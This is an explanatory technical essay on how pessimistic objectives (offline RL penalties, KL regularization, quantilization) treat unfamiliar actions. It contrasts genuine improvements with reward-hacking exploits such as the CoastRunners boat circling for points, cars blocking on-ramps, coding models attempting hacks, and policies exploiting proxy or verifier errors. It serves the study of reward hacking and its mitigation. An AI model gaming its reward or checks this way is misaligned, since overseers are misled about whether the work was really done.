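# Telling Novel Good Behavior from Novel Bad Behavior under Pessimistic Objectives

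## Why a high score for an unfamiliar action has two explanations

A pessimistic objective trains or steers an AI system by valuing each option near the low end of what the evidence allows. This barely lowers the value of an option with plenty of evidence, but it can greatly lower the value of one with hardly any. Designers want this because AI systems often find actions that score well only because the score is wrong. But an untried action may also score well because it is better than the usual ones, and the objective lowers its value just as much.

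Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent (the system in training) takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more. The agent's policy sets the probability of each action in every situation. The true reward is what the designers want. They can rarely write it down in full, so they give the agent a proxy reward that approximates it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls whatever the proxy reward leaves out the implicit reward, so the true reward is the sum of the two.

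A proxy tends to work for the behavior its designers had in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy in terms of a reference policy, which is some trusted or existing way of behaving. A score counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulator, the reference policy imitates human drivers, the true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. But when they trained a policy to maximize average speed, its cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps didn't move.

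Human drivers rarely do that. The behavior is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the examples behind the reward estimate, so the correlation between proxy and true reward breaks down. Laidlaw and colleagues call it reward hacking when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. An exploit is a single behavior with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, while a genuine improvement has a higher true reward than the familiar alternatives.

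### A boat race and a game of Go

The best-known exploit comes from the video game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing a boat race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for those points. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way up the track, yet scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, in which designers add rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. These rewards can change which policy is best.

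The example of an improvement comes from March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. He calls it decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. Even if the move was less decisive than that, it was a good one, and nobody could have known this from its rarity in human play. Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, got the same 1 in 10,000 estimate from Google.

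The boat's behavior in the lagoon and AlphaGo's move 37 both scored highly by their own systems' measures, and people almost never do either. They differed in the kind of evidence behind those scores. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, an overview of the project, describes one network that picks moves and another that predicts the winner, trained on expert games and then on thousands of games against versions of itself. The designers wanted AlphaGo to win, and the rules of Go determine the winner however odd the moves are. AlphaGo's practice therefore supplied observations of the true reward, even in positions no human had reached, whereas the boat's practice only showed how many points it earned.

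Uncertainty about an unfamiliar action is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data. More observations would reduce it, but only if they are observations of the right thing. Another thousand circuits of the lagoon would have given a very precise estimate of the boat's score without showing whether a high score reflected good behavior.

### Three actions, two of them indistinguishable

Suppose an agent can choose among three actions. Each record shows one past use of an action and the proxy reward it received. The agent cannot see the last column of the table.

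| Action | Past records | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A is the familiar choice, B is a genuine improvement with an implicit reward of zero, and C is an exploit with an implicit reward of −0.8.

A rule whose only inputs are the number of records, the proxy reward and the reference probability must assign B and C the same value, penalty or probability, because those inputs are 1, 0.9 and 0.01 for both. A designer could break the tie arbitrarily, say by preferring whichever action comes first in the list, but this doesn't help on average. If the true rewards of B and C were swapped and everything on record stayed the same, the rule would behave the same way, so whatever it gains in one world by leaning toward B it loses in the other. Averaged over the two worlds,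 picking B or C gives a true reward of (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, while A gives 0.6. The best such a rule can do on average is stick with A, which leaves it 0.3 short of an agent that could tell B from C.

That conclusion assumes the two worlds are equally likely. If a fraction p of high-scoring novel actions are like B and the rest are like C, choosing one at random has an expected value of 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which exceeds 0.6 when p is greater than 0.625. The value of p can't be determined from the table, but a designer who cares only about the average should choose these actions if they think more than five in eight are real improvements.

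Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove a general version in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They let rewards run from 0 to 1 and allow the observed reward to differ from the true reward in any way. For every environment they construct a twin, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the distortion changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the twins apart, so it acts the same way in both. Over t steps its true rewards in the two environments add up to t, so doing well in one means doing badly in the other. Every agent's worst-case regret (its shortfall against an agent that knew the environment) is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. In their example, a house robot gets maximum reward in the shower, perhaps because water has short-circuited the sensor. It could bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out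 that the cake reward is the faulty one.

There are three ways out, and each brings in something the rule did not have.

Further observations can help tell whether an unfamiliar action is good or its high score is wrong. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can learn the reward of one state while in another, for instance from stories or from a supervisor's careful evaluation. If at most q of the states the agent observes from give false readings, a majority vote among more than 2q of them gives the true reward, so three are enough when one may be faulty. A test can also distinguish the two explanations. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) sets up an order-processing task and scripts three episodes with the same proxy score and the same true progress, including exploits and one honest failure. To tell them apart, it recalculates the score with only the suspected trick undone and checks whether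 the score drops.

Another is the right assumption about how scores go wrong. Everitt and colleagues also try limiting the number of states with false rewards, in environments where the agent can never get stuck and most states give fairly high reward. Even then, they find cases where an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence about true reward does almost as badly as possible. With a hundred risky states, its long-run regret is 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1.

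The remaining way is to use a feature of the action that the rule ignored. B and C are identical as rows in a table, but a person who read what each one does might tell them apart immediately. Anyone watching the boat could see that it never finished the race. But behavior can be misread. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models on twenty tasks, three times each, and recorded reward-hacking attempts on eighteen of them. On one task, every model triggered a flag for a pattern labelled SCAN-PKG, but the study concludes that the flagged behavior is better read as ordinary engineering.

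### Why strong search makes it worse

So far the agent has had three options, but a capable system may consider thousands, which affects how far its top score can be trusted. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that even when every estimate is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, because picking the maximum favors options whose value was overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by lukeprog, quotes textbook figures for options that are all equally good. With 3 options, the highest estimate is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error, and with 30 it is too high by about 2.

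When the candidates differ in quality, the overestimate is smaller but still grows with the number of candidates. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives it as √(V(1 − λ)) × m_N, where V is the variance of the score's errors, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects true quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half the variation in scores reflects true quality, the highest-scoring of 10 candidates is overrated by about 0.11, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by about 0.23.

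In this setting, search still helps because the winner's true quality also rises with N, although the score exaggerates it. Search becomes a problem when some scores are much less reliable than others. A commenter under lukeprog's post gives the example of ten boxes of coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random noise has shifted their labels, so that five read more than 50 and the highest reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50. Unfamiliar actions are like the noisy boxes because their scores rest on fewer records. If each record carries independent noise, the average of A's 100 records has a tenth of the error of the single record for B or C.

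Exploits add errors that aren't random, and search is good at finding them. If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit that outscores every legitimate option, a search over 10 candidates finds at least one exploit about 1 percent of the time, and a search over 1,000 does so about 63 percent of the time.

The pattern occurs in practice with language models. Best-of-N draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one that scores highest on a reward model, a network that predicts how good a response is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose to 79.3 percent as N grew, then fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. On the reasoning problems of BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent. Larger samples included more atypical responses, which the reward model scored unreliably.

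Checking a scoring model against past data gives limited protection against falsely high scores. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no policy could beat random assignment. A standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate outcomes under other assignments, still showed employment gains of around 60 percent. They also prove that such false gains can arise even when the model is accurate and stable on historical data and choices made with one half of the data are checked on the other half. Optimization moves decisions away from the cases where the model was accurate, and biases that were small in those cases can become large in the new ones.

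The same thing happens when AI systems revise themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep any rewrite that scored better on a small test set. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements, below the five in eight needed to justify choosing B or C without further information.

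Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that moves each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, with a stronger correction for noisier estimates. This corrects the average overestimate if those expectations are sound. It would lower the estimates for B and C by the same amount, since their records are the same.

Six approaches to unfamiliar behavior start from this position. The offline reinforcement learning approach ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a penalty that grows as evidence becomes scarcer, so B and C must both overcome a large penalty to rank above A. The KL approach penalizes the agent for departing from the reference policy, so B and C become more probable only as far as their extra proxy reward outweighs the penalty. The quantilizer approach samples at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's behavior,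 so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that policy. The reward-bound approach subtracts a separate uncertainty estimate from each response's score. The aim is for some feature of the responses to make that estimate larger for C than for B. In the precedent approach, the agent defers to a trusted mentor when an action would cause something that has never happened before. The verification approach tests novel behavior directly, in some domains by formal proof checking, so B can pass and C can fail based on what they do.

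## The offline reinforcement learning view: choose what the data support

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of past records and cannot collect more. Each record gives a situation (a state), the action someone took, the reward that followed and the next state. Learning from hospital files or logs of human driving, for example, avoids the danger of letting a half-trained agent experiment on patients or in traffic.

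An ordinary agent that overrates an action will try it, get a disappointing reward and lower its estimate. An offline agent can't do this, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou et al., 2020) points out. But it still looks for the action with the highest estimated value, which may well be one that hardly appears in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the simplest case, an agent that keeps a table of values initialized with random numbers. If an action was never taken, its entry stays random, and if that number happens to be high, the agent will choose the action. A neural network extrapolates instead of keeping a random number, but nothing corrects its extrapolations either. The errors also spread, because an action's estimated value includes the estimated value of the states it leads to.

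*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) isolates the effect of trying out actions. Two networks with the same architecture learned Atari games from the same stream of experience, but only one chose the actions. That network learned from the data, while the passive one generally failed to. Across 57 games, the two networks preferred different actions in more than 75 percent of states on average, even after 100 million steps of training.

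### Estimate, subtract, act

The usual remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, turn this into an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. The task lasts H steps, and each step pays a reward between 0 and 1. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backward. At each step h, it does the following for every state x and action a:

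1. It estimates the action's value from the records, as the expected reward plus the value of the state that comes next.
2. It computes a penalty Γ_h(x, a) for the uncertainty in that estimate.
3. It subtracts the penalty. If the result is negative it becomes 0, and if it exceeds H − h + 1, the most reward still available, it becomes that number.
4. It picks the action with the highest result in each state. That result becomes the state's value when the algorithm moves back to step h − 1.

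With probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small number the designer chooses, the penalty must be at least as large as the error in the estimate for every state and action at once. Agents that can still explore often add the same quantity as a bonus instead of subtracting it, so that they visit poorly understood states and learn about them. An offline agent with this bonus would choose those states without ever learning whether they were good.

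Penalties carry backward through the task, so an action recorded thousands of times still gets a low value if it leads to a state where every option has only a few records.

The three actions from the earlier table make a one-step task. Suppose the penalty is 1/√n, where n is the number of records for an action, since the error of an average shrinks at that rate. A has 100 records and a mean reward of 0.6, so it scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. B and C have one record each and score 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which the algorithm raises to 0. The agent chooses A. B would need seven records with a mean of 0.9 to overtake A, because 0.9 − 1/√6 is about 0.49 and 0.9 − 1/√7 is about 0.52.

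By then C's records would probably have shown its low value, if they measure the true reward. Jin and colleagues use an example in which rewards vary randomly around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. With that much noise, C's record of 0.9 is a lucky draw from an action worth 0.1. After six more records, C would still score above 0.5 only about 3 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for B.

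But if the records contain the proxy reward, C also reaches seven records with a mean of 0.9 and overtakes A exactly when B does. Jin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the recorded rewards and transitions come from the task the agent is supposed to solve. Their penalty protects against having too little data, but it protects against a wrong score only while exploits are rare in the records. That may be true of old human data but not of data from an agent that has already found the exploit.

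### Where the lost value comes from

Jin and colleagues measure an agent's loss as the value of the optimal policy minus the value of the policy the agent chose. They prove that this loss is the sum of three parts.

*Spurious correlation* is the amount by which the agent overestimated the value of its own policy. It is an instance of the optimizer's curse, and it is named for the link between the agent's choice and the error in its estimates. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is the amount by which the agent underestimated the value of the optimal policy. *Optimization error* is the value the agent loses, by its own estimates, when it does not pick the action it rates highest. This error is never positive for an agent that always picks that action.

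In symbols, let ι_h(x, a) be the error at step h, meaning the correct result of the one-step calculation minus the agent's estimate. Write π* for the optimal policy, π̂ for the chosen one and Q̂_h for the agent's estimates. Then

loss = −Σ_h E_π̂[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[ι_h] + Σ_h E_π*[Q̂_h(π*) − Q̂_h(π̂)],

where E_π averages over the states and actions that policy π produces, and Q̂_h(π) is the average estimate of the actions π would take in a given state.

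The table below shows how the parts add up in the example for the pessimistic agent and for an agent that has no penalty and happens to break the tie between B and C by choosing C. The true rewards are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, so B is optimal.

| Part of the loss | No penalty, picks C | Penalty of 1/√n, picks A |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0 = 0.9 |
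| Optimization error | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Pessimism removes the spurious correlation. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it covers, no estimate is too high, so this part can't be positive. What remains is the intrinsic uncertainty, and the penalty can make that worse, as it does for B. Jin and colleagues show that the total still satisfies

loss ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[Γ_h(s_h, a_h)],

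where s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h. The average is over the states and actions that the optimal policy would produce, so penalties anywhere else don't matter. In a task with a limited number of states and no randomness in what follows an action, each penalty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the optimal action appears in the data. Four times as many records of the right behavior halve the bound. The rest of the data can be full of bad behavior, and the agent can do better than whoever produced the records, as long as they did the right thing often enough at each step.

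This works even if the agent doesn't know which policy is optimal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives a more general form of the result: a pessimistic agent can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. In the example, A's penalty is 0.1, so the agent's choice can be at most 0.2 worse than A.

The same formula gives no useful guarantee relative to a good policy outside the data. B's penalty is 1, so the agent's choice can be at most 2 worse than B, but any choice meets that bound because rewards only run from 0 to 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also acknowledges that the learned policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value is high.

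A better algorithm can't remove this drawback in general. Jin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a task and a dataset on which the ratio of its loss to the uncertainty along the optimal policy's path averages at least a fixed constant. Their proof covers tasks whose rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features. For these tasks, the pessimistic guarantee matches the limit up to factors that grow with the number of features and steps. The result covers only the worst case and doesn't show how often unrecorded actions are good.

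### Why naive methods need data about every policy

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what happens without a penalty. They bound the loss of any decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate. The bound adds the largest overestimate of any option to a second quantity, which is small as long as at least one good option isn't badly underestimated. A single large overestimate can therefore lead to a bad choice, while underestimates do little harm if one good option has a sound estimate.

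A naive method treats its estimates from the data as accurate, so it is safe only if the data are informative about every policy it might choose. This is a huge demand because there can be so many policies. If a policy assigns one move to every square of a grid, then a grid of 64 squares with four possible moves on each has 4^64 policies, or about 3 × 10^38.

Their example has 1,000 actions that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The first returns 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 tries of it. Each of the others returns 1 with probability 0.01 and has been tried once. At least one of these 999 actions almost certainly returned 1 on its only try, which gives it a perfect average, while the first action almost certainly failed at least once. The naive method therefore picks one of the bad actions nearly every time, despite having plenty of data on an excellent one. With a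 penalty of 1/√n, the first action scores about 0.98, and the bad actions that succeeded on their only try score 0.

Buckman and colleagues set the strength of the penalty with a number α between 0 and 1. Raising α reduces the part of their bound that depends on the most uncertain policy, and at α = 1 that part disappears. But raising α also gives more weight to uncertainty about good policies, up to twice as much, so the best setting is generally strictly between 0 and 1. The penalty also has to differ between options, because subtracting the same large constant from every estimate would turn them all into lower bounds without changing which option ranks first.

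They also argue that real tasks resemble the example with 1,000 actions. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data contain little information about most of them, so a policy that looks good by mistake is probably bad. This is plausible for policies picked blindly from all possible ones, but less clear for options that a capable system has already selected for some reason other than a lucky score.

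They tested the theory in a gridworld with 64 squares, where each move had a 20 percent chance of going in a random direction. In one experiment, the dataset had 2,000 moves and the policy that produced them ranged from random to optimal. In another, the dataset grew from 1 move to 200,000. The results matched the theory's predictions. The naive method did badly on data from a policy that nearly always made the same moves, because many squares then had no records of the alternatives. It improved as the data became more varied or more plentiful. Penalizing uncertainty worked best overall. A cruder method, which penalized any departure from the recorded behavior, did better than plain imitation but didn't approach the optimal policy even with a very large dataset, because its penalty remained however much data there was.

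They used neural networks for four MinAtar games, simplified versions of Atari games, with 500,000 recorded moves per dataset. They tested only the cruder penalty because they thought there was no sound way yet to compute uncertainty for neural networks. The pessimistic agent copied near-optimal data successfully and improved somewhat on more exploratory data. The naive agent did well on fully exploratory data and poorly on data from a near-optimal policy. In Freeway, however, the penalty held the agent back because the unpenalized estimates were good enough to use. The naive agent played that game almost optimally when the data were moderately random, while the pessimistic agent barely improved on imitation.

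### Penalties for neural networks

Counting records works for a table of actions but not for a robot, which may never be in exactly the same position twice. Deep learning methods therefore need a substitute for the count n.

Conservative Q-learning, Kumar and colleagues' method, changes how the agent learns its Q-function, the network that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. Ordinary training fits these estimates to the recorded rewards and outcomes. Conservative Q-learning adds a term, with weight α, that lowers the estimates for actions the current policy favors and raises them for actions in the data. The two effects roughly cancel for a favored action that is common in the data.

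In a one-step task, the added term lowers an action's estimate by α(μ/β − 1), where μ is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the data. Suppose the policy in the example splits its choices evenly between A and B, and α is 0.01. B makes up 1 percent of the data, so its estimate falls by 0.49, from 0.9 to 0.41. A makes up 98 percent, so its estimate rises from 0.6 to about 0.605, and the policy moves back toward A. The term would lower C's estimate by the same amount as B's if the policy chose C as often. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is a lower bound on its true value, although the estimates of single actions may still be too high. The α needed for this bound shrinks as the data grow.

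Other methods first learn a model of the environment, which predicts what each action leads to, and then train the agent inside that model. The agent may then learn to choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) guards against this by training four models on the same data and comparing their predictions. Where any two differ by more than a set threshold, the method treats the state and action as unknown and sends the simulated agent to a state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a very low reward. Kidambi and colleagues note that the model may be accurate in some of the places labeled unknown, because the label means only that they can't guarantee its accuracy. The agent therefore also loses improvements that the model had predicted correctly.

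The agent can't make up for poor data either. Kidambi and colleagues trained it on two datasets of equal size, one collected by a partly trained policy and the other by a random policy. On a simulated four-legged robot, it scored 3,663 with the partly trained policy's data and 1,001 with the random data. On a hopping robot, the scores were 3,642 and 2,354.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses a gradual penalty instead of a threshold. It replaces the reward r with r − λu, where u measures the model's uncertainty about an action's outcome and λ sets how heavily that uncertainty counts. In practice, several models each predict an outcome and a standard deviation for it, and u is the largest of those standard deviations. The agent can take a few uncertain steps if they lead to high enough reward, whereas under MOReL a single unknown step ends the simulated run.

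Two tasks tested whether such an agent could go beyond its data. In the first, the data showed a simulated two-legged "cheetah" running, and the rewards were recalculated so that jumping was also rewarded. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new rewards, and the trained agent scored 4,017. In the second, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle after training on data of it running straight ahead. The best recorded run scored 2,312, and the agent scored 2,531. Without the penalty, the same method scored 2,971 on the first task and only 14 on the second.

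This is the best evidence in these studies that pessimism can permit novel good behavior. Nobody had recorded a jumping cheetah, but the models had learned enough about its body to predict a jump, so the penalty stayed small. Similarly, B could overtake A with very few records of its own if related actions made its outcome predictable. However, the new rewards did measure what Yu and colleagues wanted. If several models learned the scoring of CoastRunners from enough data, they would all predict a high score in the lagoon, and the penalty there would be small too.

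These methods also depend on good uncertainty estimates. Yu and colleagues say their estimate has no theoretical guarantee, although it worked well enough in their tests. In *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2021) blame poor estimates for earlier failures of uncertainty penalties. Their method keeps the agent close to the recorded actions early in training, while the networks' uncertainty estimates improve, and then gradually relaxes that constraint.

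Researchers still disagree about how much pessimism offline agents need. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the explicit penalty. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) disputes the advice to keep pessimism as mild as possible to help generalization. It proves that an agent can generalize optimally under any amount of pessimism, as long as the pessimism respects the task's symmetries. For example, if a maze and its mirror image require mirrored moves, the penalties should mirror each other too. Uneven data can break this symmetry by making one version look riskier than the other. Adding transformed copies of the records can help restore it.

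## The KL view: stay close to a reference policy

An offline agent has only a dataset, but the developers of a language model usually start with a model that already writes sensible text, and they want to improve it without making its writing worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they ask people to compare responses, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Like other proxies, the reward model is least reliable on unfamiliar text.

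The standard precaution is to treat the original model as the reference policy and penalize the new policy in proportion to its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the reference. To compute the divergence, we take the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the actions the new policy takes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so an action that has become twenty times as likely counts as log 20, or about 3 nats, in that average.

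### The objective and its solution

In a single situation, the new policy π should maximize

Σ_y π(y)R(y) − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the reference policy, R(y) is the proxy reward of action y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the expected proxy reward and the second is the KL divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add the term λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to the objective and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

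R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is only one such optimum because, as *Advantage Matching* (2026) points out, the objective is strictly concave whenever β is positive.

For the three actions in the earlier table, with β = 0.1, we multiply A's probability by exp(6) and the probabilities of B and C by exp(9), then divide all three by Z. The probabilities of B and C therefore each increase by a factor of exp(3), or about 20, relative to A's.

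| Action | Reference probability | Proxy reward | New probability | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.709 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.1 |

The expected proxy reward rises from 0.61 to 0.69, while the expected true reward falls from about 0.60 to 0.57. If the agent's score had been the true reward, the same β would have given B 17 percent and C almost nothing, for an expected true reward of 0.65.

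The penalty depends on how rare an action is, not on how good it is. *GARDO* (2025) shows that, at the optimum, the odds between two outputs equal their odds under the reference times exp(ΔR/β), where ΔR is the difference in their proxy rewards. B and C have the same reference probability and the same proxy reward, so they stay equally likely at every β. Halving β to 0.05 would raise the probability of each to about 45 percent.

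Changing the penalty can't fix this. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies training in which a program, the verifier, accepts or rejects each answer and sometimes accepts a wrong one. It proves, with a swapping argument like the earlier one about B and C, that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers. A KL penalty uses only the policies and the score, so the result covers it. Checking some of the accepted answers for correctness supplies the missing information.

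In practice, training doesn't reach the formula's optimum exactly. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe the optimum as a filter that makes accepted answers more common but keeps the proportions of right and wrong ones among them. They trained a small network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that also accepted one wrong answer per problem. At the start, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5 percent. When all 64 accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16 percent on average, with wide variation between runs. At a higher learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points.

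All the problems share the network's weights, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the same mistake more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes the mistake less likely. Training may therefore favor either an exploit or a correct answer with the same score, depending largely on how many problems reward the mistake.

### Why designers use it anyway

If the reference policy gives an action zero probability, any policy that takes it has infinite KL divergence from the reference, so no proxy reward is high enough to make the agent take it. If the designers' reference policy never does some terrible thing, the agent will never do it either.

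Actions that are rare under the reference policy remain possible, but they need a higher proxy reward to become likely. To become as likely as A, an action with reference probability p needs a proxy reward β log(0.98/p) higher than A's. At β = 0.1, that difference is 0.46 for an action the reference takes once in 100 times and 0.92 for one it takes once in 10,000. A scores 0.6 and the maximum is 1, so neither action can become as likely as A. Google estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37. If A were the only alternative, an action that rare with a perfect score would have a probability of about half a percent.

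This tradeoff is reasonable if the score is reliable only near the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that staying close keeps the proxy accurate but limits how much the policy can learn. *SAGE* (2026) criticizes the KL penalty for neglecting correct lines of reasoning that the reference rarely produces. The penalty may not be the only cause of this neglect, since *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces the loss of alternative solutions to reward maximization itself, which the KL term counteracts.

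Training without a reference policy can lead a model to overfit the reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared well-tuned KL training with an objective that rewards randomness and has no reference policy. The KL-trained models drifted slowly and stayed close to where they began. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained without a reference kept drifting away and eventually overfitted, even with extremely tight limits on the size of each training step.

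### How far is too far

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preference labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

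The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gain in gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the method and the proxy model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the other at log d = a/b − 1. Beyond the peak, additional optimization does harm. They had chosen the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it also predicted the results for 60,000 responses (about 10 nats).

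These curves support staying close to the reference, but not necessarily using a KL penalty to do so. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably raising the gold score, so in effect it stopped training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit of 10 nats can allow more improvement with best-of-N than with reinforcement learning.

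Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the same pattern appears across methods and model sizes. Retraining the reward model on new feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

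Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the safe distance depends on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy picks among them without knowing which are good. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain over the reference is at most

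σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the comparisons become the limit, and a bigger budget only gives the agent more room to exploit errors. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow. If p is 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 38 percent.

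Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best achievable gold score. Log M explained 99.0 percent, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed matters a great deal here. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when the proxy is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Suppose one in 100 million of the reference policy's responses has a mistaken proxy reward of 10,000. A policy that gives such a response one time in 1,000 gains 10 in expected proxy reward, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.01 nats. The policy is almost identical to the reference, so its true reward barely changes, but its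 proxy reward makes it look like a huge success.

They prove this is possible whenever the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The policy can then have arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL. If the errors and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit.

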